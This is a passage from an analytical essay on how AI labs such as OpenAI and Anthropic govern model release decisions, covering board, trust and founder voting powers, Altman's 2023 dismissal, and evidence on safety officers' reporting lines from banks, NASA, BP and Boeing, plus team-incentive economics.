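The companies also differ in who can change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and leadership decides whether to adopt them, so the executive bound by the framework can also change it.

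Mowshowitz also criticizes Anthropic's version, arguing that the policy ultimately relies on people trusting the company, because the company can change it at any time. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Some of the changes gave outsiders more power. In April the trust gained the right to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Even so, if the company has revised a policy three times since March, it is hard to judge in June whether an executive followed the version in force in March.

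The policy may already have been seriously tested. Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. It is unclear which part, and therefore whether the board or the trust had to approve anything.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
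|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Staff, with no named owner | Internal experts, with no named owner |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group (collective, but the chair has the last word) | Colleagues and usually outside experts, who comment separately |
| Decides | Chief executive or designated person (individual) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (joint) |
| Hears about the decision | Board committee, which can demand reports | Board and trust, which receive the Risk Report and the decision |
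| Can reverse or block it | Board (collective) | Board, through its general authority over management; board and trust must both approve if marginal risk plays a major role (collective) |
| Is dissent on record? | The group's reasoning is, but a minority view may not be | Yes, as internal feedback on Risk Reports |
| Does dissent reach the board? | Only if someone asks for it or passes it on | Yes, usually after the decision |
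| Changes the rules | Chief executive or designated person (individual) | Board, after consulting the trust (collective) |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

It is unclear who prepares, advises on and makes release decisions at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, or whether their boards hear about dissent. Meta has published a framework, which OpenAI says partly inspired its own choice of which dangers to track.

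More is known about who could overrule a lab's chief executive. Google's chief executive can overrule the head of Google DeepMind without involving any board. Mark Zuckerberg has extra voting rights at Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Directors who opposed him over a release would therefore risk their seats, since he has a large say in whether they keep them. Elon Musk is in a similar position at xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. SpaceX's recent share listing concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

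### Can a board discipline executives it did not choose?

After a board reverses a model's release, it still has to decide what to do about the people who wanted to release it. The safety frameworks contain almost nothing about this.

The head of product who kept the date was hired by the chief executive, who also reviews his work, proposes his bonus and can dismiss him. If the directors think he was reckless, the simplest course is to ask the chief executive to act. The chief executive may refuse, perhaps because punishing him would draw attention to the chief executive's own part in the decision. The directors can then give in, override the chief executive and damage a relationship they rely on, or look for a new chief executive, which few boards would do over a head of product.

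The directors also get much of their information about him from his boss, the chief executive. He knows that the chief executive will decide his next bonus, so if the directors call him in, he has little reason to mention that his boss knew about the untested checks and left the date unchanged.

A board could partly avoid this by questioning executives without the chief executive in the room. It could also insist on approving the appointment, pay and dismissal of a few important people, such as the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy provides for this, and OpenAI's framework has leadership appoint the group's chair. The board's remaining option is to dismiss the chief executive, which OpenAI's board has tried.

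### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had lost its confidence. The board's formal position was unusually strong because, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains, the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, under a structure Altman had helped design. He still returned within five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had pressed for his return, as had venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

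Sutskever was both a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, so he worked for Altman, the man he voted to dismiss. Within days he said publicly that he regretted it, and he signed a letter in which most of the staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned. He then lost his board seat. Although he had a vote over the chief executive, he was still tied to the company in other ways, including through colleagues who wanted Altman back.

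Boards can still overrule a chief executive in some cases. OpenAI's directors explained themselves badly when they fired theirs, and a better prepared board might have kept more of the staff on its side. The directors also chose the most drastic action available. Delaying a release by three weeks would hurt investors and employees much less than losing a popular chief executive, and staff would not threaten to resign en masse over a head of product. But the episode did weaken the threat of dismissal behind a board's smaller requests, because chief executives now know that OpenAI's was reinstated.

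OpenAI's next attempt at board oversight, the Safety and Security Committee of May 2024, had a more obvious flaw, because Altman helped lead it. In Bovens's terms, he was both the actor being held to account and a member of the forum judging him. He had left the committee by September, and a spokesperson later declined to comment on his departure, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

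The directors' duties have since become clearer. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain considers the most important to be that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions on safety and security. A director who wants to delay a release therefore has a good answer to anyone who complains about lost revenue. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The concession may not last, and a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should its structure get in the way of a share listing. The concession also covers only how directors think about safety, and doesn't give them control over the pay or careers of the executives below Altman.

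### Anthropic's board and trust

While OpenAI was in turmoil, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He said it could not, according to TIME. The companies differ, but Anthropic's board could also dismiss its chief executive. The pressure that brought Altman back to OpenAI came from people with money and jobs at stake, and Anthropic has such people too.

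Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its outside lawyers designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to bring together experts in AI and ethics, whose power over the board would grow over time, as they explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

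An early copy of Anthropic's share filing, which Reuters obtained in September 2026, described a board of seven. The trust elects four directors. The founders' company and the ordinary shareholders elect the other three: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and someone Anthropic had not yet named. NDTV Profit points out that the trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive themselves. They would have to persuade their four directors to do it, or replace them with people who would.

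This extra step helps because a falling share price would not hurt the trustees personally, and they could replace a director who gave way under pressure. But a crisis like OpenAI's would test them severely. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion when its board dismissed Altman, and a Reuters report carried by KSL put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion.

The trust can also be weaker than it looks. In June 2026 Fortune reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors had a power of termination, which it called a "kill switch". After the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders, whom the trust is supposed to check, can overrule it if employees join them.

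Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic, so the committee avoids the flaw in OpenAI's first safety committee. Its powers are less clear. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Risk Reports go to the whole board, where Dario Amodei would be judging a decision he had just made, with his sister as chair.

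Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do this, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most of the board. An executive who didn't want to bring her a complaint about her brother could take it to the lead independent director, Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

### The founders' vote

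A majority of Anthropic's seven co-founders decides how to use the share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to The Straits Times. Dario Amodei has one of the seven votes, and the other six co-founders all work in the company he runs.

Only some of their reporting lines are known. According to Observer, McCandlish, now chief architect, and the chief technology officer both reported to Daniela Amodei in late 2025. She presumably reports to her brother, Dario. Tom Brown is chief compute officer, Chris Olah leads research, and Jack Clark works mainly on policy, but it is not known whether they or Kaplan report directly to Dario Amodei.

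The chief executive has authority over the work of these six, but any four of them can outvote him. They could use the founders' share to deny him or his sister a seat on the board, because it outweighs all the other votes in those elections combined. In most companies, a group of executives who have lost confidence in their boss can complain to the board or resign. At Anthropic they can also take away his board seat. The founders own roughly equal stakes, according to The Next Web, so none has an obvious financial advantage over the others.

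The founders can't use their vote to stop a model's release, because it covers elections and other shareholder business. They also can't use it to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, because that would take a majority of the board, and the trust chooses the majority. If Kaplan thought a model was too dangerous, his signature as Responsible Scaling Officer, assuming he still has that job, would matter far more than his vote as a founder.

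A founder who wanted to use the vote against the chief executive would need three allies, while the Amodeis need only two if they agree with each other. The seven have worked together since before they left OpenAI, and voting a friend off the board is harder than disagreeing with him in a meeting. Sutskever's experience suggests that people in this position may quickly change their minds once they see the consequences.

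Founders lose their place in the group, and their vote with it, if they resign, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause". A founder who quits in protest over safety therefore gives up the vote. It is unclear who decides what counts as cause. If the chief executive can bring about such a removal, he can get rid of an opponent's vote. Otherwise, a founder can oppose him and keep the vote even after losing an argument or a job title.

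Executives who joined later have no part in the arrangement. They include Rahul Patil, the chief technology officer, and Vitaly Gudanets, the chief information security officer, who both joined in 2025. Employees other than the founders will get a special class of shares that carries votes on only a few matters. If Gudanets were in the same position as the head of security in the hospital case, he would depend on the Responsible Scaling Policy and on any superiors willing to listen.

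The founders' vote also gives them power without a duty to explain how they use it. They can judge the Amodeis as directors. Collective accountability would require that someone could question the seven about their own votes and penalise them for voting badly, but no one has a clear right to do either.

The arrangement starts to lapse when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. According to KSL, the board will later split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so shareholders will need several elections to replace all the directors they choose. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he worries that its trustees look better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety.

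## Does it matter whom the safety leader reports to?

Vetoes and appeals to the board help only if people are willing to use them, and most people who could use them report to a boss. In the hospital case, the head of security asked for a three-week delay and gave way when the chief executive kept the original date. She might have pressed harder or gone to the board if someone other than the chief executive had decided her bonus and whether she kept her job.

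Some people want a lab's safety staff to be independent of the executives who build and sell the models. Others want them to work inside research, as OpenAI's now do. No study seems to have compared the two arrangements at AI labs. The nearest evidence comes from banks, corporate security departments, and three organisations that moved their safety staff after a disaster.

### Independence and integration

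The argument for making the safety leader independent of the head of research is about who controls her pay and tenure. If he sets her bonus, he doesn't have to threaten her to influence what she says. She can guess that a third request for a delay this year would be unwelcome, so she asks for one week instead of three, or describes a serious problem as moderate. Because nobody has overruled her, the board finds no objection on record. If he controlled neither her pay nor her tenure, she would risk less by giving an unwelcome opinion, though her judgement would be no better. The board could also put more trust in her approval, because it would have less reason to suspect that she felt she had no choice.

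But a safety leader outside research depends on the researchers for most of what she knows. If she often causes delays, they may answer only the questions she asks and stop mentioning odd results over lunch. Her staff may also fall behind technically, because the methods change quickly and the people who invent them work in another department. Researchers who think of safety as her department's job may pay less attention to it.

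Integration gives safety staff the earlier information that Chen wanted from OpenAI's merger, and with it some influence over the design. In the hospital case, a security engineer who had joined the planning in December might have got the account checks finished by February, which would have made a delay unnecessary.

People who work with a team every day risk adopting its way of thinking. They share its deadline, get some of the credit for the launch, and like its members. This can happen even when nobody pressures them, so a different reporting line would only partly prevent it.

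The better arrangement depends partly on whether a lab's safety staff more often learn about dangers too late or fail to insist on a delay. The studies of reporting lines don't separate these two failures. Different studies also measure different things that come with a reporting line, such as pay or access to the board, which is one reason their results are hard to combine.

### Risk officers at banks

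A bank's chief risk officer has a job much like a head of safety's. The officer watches for dangers across the whole company and often has to tell profitable departments to scale back. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) describes a possible conflict with the chief executive, who may concentrate on increasing sales, assets and profits while the risk officer tries to limit the risks the bank takes to get them.

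They recorded how 372 American banks were organised in 2006, then looked at the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, the worst of the financial crisis. They knew the risk officer's reporting line for only 85 of the banks, mostly larger ones. The risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of these and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 fell into neither group.

The 85 banks lost an average of about 26% of their share value. The seven with a reporting line to the board did about 24 percentage points better than banks with a reporting line to neither the board nor the chief executive, and the six with a line to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. These estimates allow for differences in size, capital, lending and governance. Return on equity, a measure of profit, showed the same pattern.

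Several other arrangements that sound prudent didn't clearly help. A seat on the bank's executive board made no clear difference, and all six of the risk officers who reported to the chief executive had one. Banks with a dedicated risk committee did worse than banks without one unless the committee met often. The main estimates put the break-even point at about six meetings a year, and the average committee met four times.

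These effects are large, but they rest on 13 banks. With only six banks in a group, a single collapse could change the result substantially. Share returns also measure shareholders' losses, not the harm a bank did to borrowers or taxpayers. Aebi and colleagues nevertheless recommend putting the chief executive and the risk officer at the same level, ideally with both reporting to the board. They warn that this may lower a bank's performance in normal times, because a strict risk officer turns down business that rivals accept. The equivalent for a lab would be slower releases, even in periods when nothing was going to go wrong.

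Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, had more data but asked a different question. They studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, and built a yearly index of the strength of each one's risk function. The index combines whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and whether the board's risk committee had financial experience and met more often than average. It doesn't include whom the risk officer reported to.

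Their main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with a stronger risk function before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, a fairly ordinary difference between two banks, was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. From 1995 to 2010, investors rewarded strong risk functions only in the crisis years, so a chief executive who strengthened the risk function in 2004 would have had little to show shareholders until 2007.

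Having a chief risk officer can't by itself have protected these banks, since all of them had one by 2008, up from 40% in 1994. Ellul and Yerramilli considered the possibility that banks appoint risk officers to please their supervisors and leave the real power with traders and top executives. They used the risk officer's pay as one measure of whether the officer had real power. They also cite Keys and colleagues (2009), who found that mortgage lenders' loans defaulted less often where the risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' pay.

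### Do careful banks just hire strong risk officers?

Both studies have an obvious problem. A cautious bank may avoid dubious mortgages and also appoint a powerful risk officer, because the same people make both decisions. Its good results in a crisis would then come from its caution, and a reckless bank would gain nothing by copying its organisation chart.

Aebi and colleagues measured the reporting line in 2006, before the crisis, so they can rule out the simplest form of reverse causation, in which crisis losses led banks to change the line. They also controlled for each bank's performance in the 1998 crisis, a rough sign of its lasting habits, and the result held among the 75 banks old enough to include. To go further, they would have needed something that changed a bank's reporting line without otherwise affecting its performance, and they concede that nothing suitable exists.

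Ellul and Yerramilli found direct evidence of the problem. Banks that had the worst days in 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and did not strengthen those functions any more than other banks did. This pattern seems to reflect a lasting attitude to risk more than learning from 1998.

They dealt with it partly by comparing each bank with itself over time. When a bank's risk function grew stronger by one standard deviation, its tail risk tended to be about 13% lower the next year. Permanent differences in how cautious banks are can't explain that, but a bank becoming more cautious can. For example, a new chief executive might sell the risky business and promote the risk officer in the same month.

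To get around this, the study replaced each bank's own decision with how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. The result held, but it is reliable only if similar-sized banks didn't also change together in other ways that affected their risk. A 1999 law had just let banks into new lines of business, and this may have affected the biggest banks most. A further test used each bank's own history to separate cause from effect and gave the same answer. But its built-in check came out perfectly, which econometricians often treat as a sign that the check had little power to detect problems.

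Strong risk functions more likely than not did some good, but it is much less certain that the reporting line did. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board committee, lower tail risk in the crisis was associated mainly with the latter. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither factor had a clear effect alone. This could mean that a risk officer needs directors who understand the subject and meet often enough to listen, though 72 banks may be too few to tell.

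### Heads of security

Companies outside banking have argued for years about whom the head of security should report to. The job usually grew out of the information technology (IT) department. IANS Research's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) traces it from a specialist in IT operations to an executive who reports to the chief information officer, or sometimes to the chief executive or a chief risk officer. There is still no standard arrangement. *No. 12* of the newsletter Material Incidents found more than 80 reporting structures in American companies' annual filings. The chief executive was the second most common superior, which surprised the author.

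The usual objection to putting security under IT is a conflict of interest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Can the CISO Reporting Line Reveal Intel on Data Breach Causation?* presents the argument that a good chief information officer wants to collect as much valuable data as possible, while the head of security wants there to be less to steal. A lab's head of product and head of security have much the same conflict over how many people should have access to a powerful model.

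*The Influence of a Good Relationship* (Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues, 2018) is probably the best published study. It found that internal auditors and security staff got on better when the head of security reported independently of IT. A better relationship was associated with detecting more security incidents, both before and after they had done serious harm. This supports independence indirectly, since the reporting line affects the relationship and the relationship affects detection. It also complicates the argument that independence isolates people, because here it seems to have helped security staff work with internal audit, though internal audit also checks other departments' work.

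Forrester's *Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs* makes the bolder claim that companies whose security staff report to the chief executive suffer fewer breaches. In its survey, 19% of security decision-makers aligned with the chief executive estimated that their company had suffered three to five breaches, compared with 29% of those aligned with IT and 27% of those aligned with a risk department. These are respondents' own estimates, and the reporting line may not explain the difference, since a company that takes security seriously may both have its head of security report to the chief executive and buy better defences. The figures also don't show how many in each group had more than five breaches.

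Varghese and Bui (2026), in *From Oversight to Resilience*, say there is limited evidence on the relationship between how companies organise the head of security's job and how well they respond to attacks. They are comparing reporting lines in company filings with what happened after breaches, but have not reported results. For now, a lab that stops having its head of security report to the head of product has a sensible argument for doing so, but little data to support it.

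### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers who suspected damage tried three times to get images of the wing, but mission managers did not pursue the images.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The shuttle programme's managers were responsible for its cost and schedule, and also controlled the technical requirements and the waivers that let a shuttle fly without meeting them. The safety staff depended on the programme for much of their funding. They attended meetings about the foam but contributed little. The headquarters safety office that NASA set up after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no direct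 authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

The board called for an independent technical authority to control technical requirements and all waivers of them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named engineers for particular systems. In 2006 NASA moved the authority to engineering leaders at its field centres, who were still outside the programme's chain of command.

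Reviewers disagreed about how much had changed at NASA after the Columbia accident. An outside task group checked the agency's preparations for the next flight, and in 2005 seven of its members wrote separately to criticise NASA's leaders, partly for letting launch dates drive the work.

A clearer test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to approve the next launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to them and decided to launch anyway. They didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove that Griffin was right. But unlike the engineers' request for images of Columbia's wing, this objection reached the top of the agency.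 It got there before the launch, from people whose jobs did not depend on the schedule, and everybody knew who had overruled it.

### BP after Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and starting the oil spill discussed earlier. In *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission on the spill traced the blowout mainly to management failures at BP and its contractors. Workers misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed, and BP had no adequate procedure for running or interpreting the test.

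BP had also changed its reporting lines shortly before the accident. According to the commission's chief counsel, its Gulf drilling group had separated engineering from operations. Three days before the explosion, the manager responsible for the well complained in an email that he no longer knew what he had the authority to decide. The change may well have been a good idea, but it left people less sure who was in charge in the weeks before the explosion.

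In September 2010 BP's incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a safety and operational risk unit under Mark Bly, who had led the company's internal investigation. Bly reported to Dudley. The unit had its own experts inside BP's operating businesses, with the authority to intervene in any of the businesses' technical activities. BP tried to combine the two positions by having the experts work beside the drilling and refinery staff but belong to a separate chain of command.

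It is hard to know how well BP's safety unit worked. BP's own counts of its most serious leaks fell steeply over the next few years, but the company also sold oilfields and two large American refineries and tied more of its managers' pay to safety. Any of these changes could explain part of the fall. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who has written books on two of BP's major accidents, argued in *Organising for Safety* (2019) that companies need strong central safety functions because structure shapes culture, though this is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. In 2022 a fire at a refinery that BP ran near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers. One accident at a company of that size is little evidence of how well the unit worked, but it shows that having a safety unit report to the chief executive does not prevent every fatal accident.

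Bly's unit was independent of the people who drilled wells, but his boss, Dudley, was responsible for both safety and profit, an important difference from what the Columbia board wanted. If Dudley had wanted a well finished quickly, Bly would have had to refuse him. In the bank data, banks with this arrangement had the worst results, though there were only six of them.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX

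Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. Investigators for the US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had been under heavy pressure to control costs and keep to schedule. They also found conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. Some of these employees knew about problems that never reached the FAA.

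Boeing's engineers used to report mainly to the business leaders of their aircraft programmes. In September 2019, on the advice of a board committee, the company announced that engineers would report through the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. It also set up a product safety organisation that would report to both the chief engineer and a new board safety committee. Engineers could keep working on the same aircraft, but they would no longer report up to the executive who needed it finished.

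In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door came off a 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the four bolts that held it. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight of the factory staff. Boeing had given its design engineers a new reporting line after their part of the company failed in 2018, but that had little bearing on this next serious failure, which came from the factory.

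A month later, an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the two crashes reported a disconnect over safety between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff. Boeing had by then also reorganised the management of the employees who do certification work for the FAA, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities to interfere with them. But it found that retaliation against them was still possible, particularly through their salaries and furlough ranking.

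### Safety staff who are also researchers

NASA's answer might work at a lab too, even though the people best able to judge a new model are often those who helped to build it. If only a dozen people understand how a model behaves when it plans an attack on a computer system, moving six of them to an independent department could leave both groups worse off. NASA had a similar problem, because only a limited number of engineers understood the shuttle's fuel tank and the technical authority had to use people who knew the hardware. Those people could stay close to the work as long as the shuttle programme did not control their authority or funding.

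A lab could do something similar by keeping safety researchers within research but having someone outside it decide their pay, promotion and dismissal. That person would still have to judge the quality of their work, which the research managers would know best. These managers could comment on technical quality without ranking anyone or proposing a bonus. However, a manager who resents a delayed launch can easily describe a careful tester as slow.

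Funding would have to be separate as well. The Columbia board asked for this because the programme had paid the people who checked its work. At a lab, the equivalent is computing power. A safety team that has to ask the head of research for the computing power to test his model isn't very independent, whoever employs its members.

However, a researcher can't judge her own work independently. Even if the board pays her, she will find it hard to see why a safeguard she designed might fail. So the people who build safeguards probably belong in research, but a small group that did not build them should judge whether they are good enough. That group would need access to the model during training, or it would miss the early information that makes integration attractive. Chen's July merger at OpenAI is therefore reasonable for the people who build safeguards, but doubtful for those who judge them.

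Career incentives threaten independence more at a lab than at a bank. A bank's risk officer can spend thirty years in risk management and move to another bank. A researcher who spends two years judging models will often want to return to building them, perhaps under the executive whose release she delayed. Many such researchers will also own shares in the company, whose value rises or falls with its releases, whoever they report to. Outside evaluators avoid some of these conflicts, but they know the model less well and may want the lab to hire them again.

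For the head of safety, the least disruptive change would be to give the board's safety committee a say over her job and pay. She could still work in research. The bank studies modestly support this, provided that the directors understand the subject and meet more than a few times a year. The committee could not settle every argument at a lab that releases something every few weeks, so she would have to appeal only about dangerous models.

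The chief executive could still overrule the safety leader, as Griffin overruled his chief engineer and head of safety. A lab could require the chief executive to put that decision in writing before the release and to send the directors her objection and the reasons for rejecting it. Under that rule, the chief executive in the hospital case would have had to sign a decision to keep the date.

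## Does sharing responsibility make people more careful or less?

If a lab's chief executive alone has to sign the decision to keep a release date, everyone knows whose decision it was. If all five senior executives have to sign, each might read the file more carefully because her own name is on it, or less carefully because four other people are reading it too. Economists have treated this mainly as a problem of incentives, while psychologists have run experiments on it, usually with students. The answer depends a good deal on what the executives share, since sharing a penalty works differently from sharing a task or a decision.

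### Sharing a penalty

The standard economic result comes from *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982), which considers a team whose members share their total output and can see only that total, not how hard each of them works. Suppose an extra hour costs one of five members $100 in effort and brings in $300. With equal shares she gets only $60 of it, so she doesn't work the hour. If all five worked an extra hour, each would receive $300 at a cost of $100.

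Dividing the money differently doesn't help. A member works the efficient amount only if she keeps all of every extra dollar she brings in, and the five members can't each keep all of the same dollar. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) fills in the details of the proof, which also assumes that people care only about their pay and effort.

Holmström's remedy is an outsider who can take money away from the team. For example, the outsider might pay all the members their full shares if the team produces as much as it would with everyone working properly, and nothing if it produces less. Each member then has a reason to work if the others do, because she would lose her whole share by slacking. Holmström thought this gave companies with outside owners an advantage over partnerships, which divide all their earnings among the partners.

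Rasmusen (1987) argued in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that the remedy doesn't generally work for people who dislike risk. He also described a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member of the team when the result is bad and gives that member what the others lose, so no outsider has to take the money. It works in more circumstances than any other contract that keeps all the money in the team, but executives seem unlikely to sign it.

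Similar arithmetic applies when a team shares a loss from an AI incident instead of a gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that proper care costs the head of security $100,000 a year in time and lost bonus, and lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident in her area from 5% to 3%. If she alone has to pay $10 million after an incident, care saves her an expected $200,000 a year (2% of $10 million), so she takes care. If five executives split the $10 million equally, her share is $2 million and care saves her only $40,000, less than it costs her. If each of the five has to pay the full $10 million, care saves her $200,000 again.

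So dividing the penalty is what weakens the incentive, and a lab can share a penalty without dividing it.

An individual penalty has a different weakness. Investigators have to work out whose area the incident came from, and if they manage this only 40% of the time, taking care is worth $80,000 to the head of security, which is less than it costs her.

In general, let *c* be the cost of care, *r* the reduction in the chance of an incident, *F* the penalty, and *q* the chance that investigators identify the right executive. Care saves her *q* × *r* × *F*, so it is worth her while when

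*q* > *c* / (*r* × *F*).

Here *c* is $100,000 and *r* × *F* is $200,000, so investigators have to identify the right person more than half the time.

| Penalty after an incident in her area | What care saves her | Is it worth $100,000? |
|---|---|---|
| $10m on her alone, if investigators always identify her | $200,000 | Yes |
| $10m split among five executives | $40,000 | No |
| $10m on each of five executives | $200,000 | Yes |
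| $10m on her alone, if investigators identify her 40% of the time | $80,000 | No |

A lab could find it hard to ensure that investigators succeed 50% of the time. Because of the problem of many hands, an investigator of the hospital break-ins could make a case against any of four people. The lab could raise the penalty instead. If investigators succeed 40% of the time, any penalty above $12.5 million would be enough. But an executive can't lose more than she has. If the lab could take at most $4 million from her, care is worth $80,000 to her even when investigators always succeed.

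It may be better to punish only carelessness. In the example, the executive pays after an incident whether or not she took care. If the lab exempts careful executives, and can reliably tell who they are, taking care removes the whole 5% chance of an incident for which she might have to pay. Care is then worth $200,000 to her even if investigators find the right person only 40% of the time, and they need to succeed only 20% of the time for care to be worth its cost to her. This is a good reason for a lab to record who asked for what before a release.

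Charging all five executives in full removes the need to work out whose area an incident came from, but it makes each of them liable for incidents in the others' areas. If each area has a 3% chance of an incident in a year even with proper care, and the areas are independent, the chance of at least one incident is about 14%. Each executive then expects to lose about $1.4 million a year, compared with $300,000 if she answers only for her own area. She would want a lot more pay, or she might work somewhere else.

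A shared penalty also gives all five a reason to hide the incident from the board if each of them stands to lose $10 million. Under individual accountability, four of them have much less to fear. The $50 million they pay in total has to go to someone outside the team, as in Holmström's remedy. Whoever receives it profits from the incident, and so shouldn't also decide whether one has happened.

A lab could combine individual and collective penalties by charging only the responsible executive when investigators can identify her, and all five executives when they can't. Care would still be worth $200,000 to her. If investigators could identify the responsible executive 40% of the time, she would expect to lose about $1 million a year, instead of $1.4 million if all five were always charged, and her colleagues would want to help find the cause.

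### Colleagues who watch one another

The main argument for shared penalties is that colleagues often know things the boss doesn't. The chief executive may not know whether the head of security tests her safeguards properly, but the head of product, whose engineers work with hers, may have a fairly good idea. If all five executives have to pay $10 million after an incident, her carelessness costs each of the other four an expected $200,000, so even the head of revenue has a reason to ask awkward questions. But each executive may hope that somebody else will ask them.

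Holmström's result covers people who deal with each other once. *Optimal Incentives for Teams* (Che and Yoo, 2001) examines people who keep working together, and finds that an employer can use the incentives they give one another. Roughly, someone who lets her colleagues down now can expect less help from them later, and this matters more to her when her pay depends on their joint results. This works only if people expect to stay. OpenAI has lost so many executives in 2026 that the threat of getting less help from colleagues next year would have little effect there.

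The small size of an executive team also helps collective penalties work. In *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) found that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only their joint output. A collective penalty that makes sense for five executives might have little effect on five hundred engineers.

Another argument for joint accountability doesn't depend on colleagues watching each other. A head of product who answers alone for both deadlines and safety will probably focus on the deadlines, which are easier to measure. In the model in Corts (2007), *Teams versus individual accountability*, joint accountability can be the best arrangement when this problem is severe, even if the company could tie pay more closely to each person's own tasks. In some circumstances, it is also best for several people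 to share a task that is hard to measure. The case for joint accountability is weaker when risk matters a lot, however, as the risk of a $10 million penalty would to most people. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, consider the opposite solution, in which declaring one person responsible solves the free-rider problem.

Small loans in the Philippines provide a field test of peer pressure. Many lenders to poor people make group members liable for each other's loans, hoping that they will choose reliable partners and press them to repay. *Group versus Individual Liability* (Giné and Karlan 2014) reports two randomised trials of this practice with a bank. In one, the bank removed group liability from existing groups in half of its lending centres, chosen at random (Karlan and Giné 2007). In the other, it randomly assigned villages to group or individual liability.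 Borrowers in both trials still met every week.

Removing group liability did not increase default, even in the long run, and the converted groups were larger after three years. J-PAL, a research network that promotes such trials, reports that converted centres were also 13.7 percentage points (37%) less likely to dissolve. The bank's staff seem to have been less convinced by the evidence on default, as they were less willing to open groups in new areas when borrowers would be liable only for their own loans.

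This is evidence against the idea that people behave well only if they are liable for each other's failures. But a bank always knows who hasn't repaid, so *q* from the worked example is 100%, and group liability could add only peer pressure, which the weekly meetings may already have supplied. At a lab, *q* is likely to be lower, and a shared penalty also makes up for investigators who can't find the right person, which the trials could not test. The trials do suggest that a lab might get much of the benefit of peer pressure by having its executives report on safety to one another every week, without penalizing anyone for a colleague's mistake.

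### Sharing a task

Executives can also share the work itself. Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of the faults in a model's safeguards and misses 20%. If a second, equally good reviewer works independently, the two together miss only 4%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 50%, together they miss 25%, which is more than the first reviewer would have missed alone. The second reviewer helps only if both still catch more than about 55% of faults.

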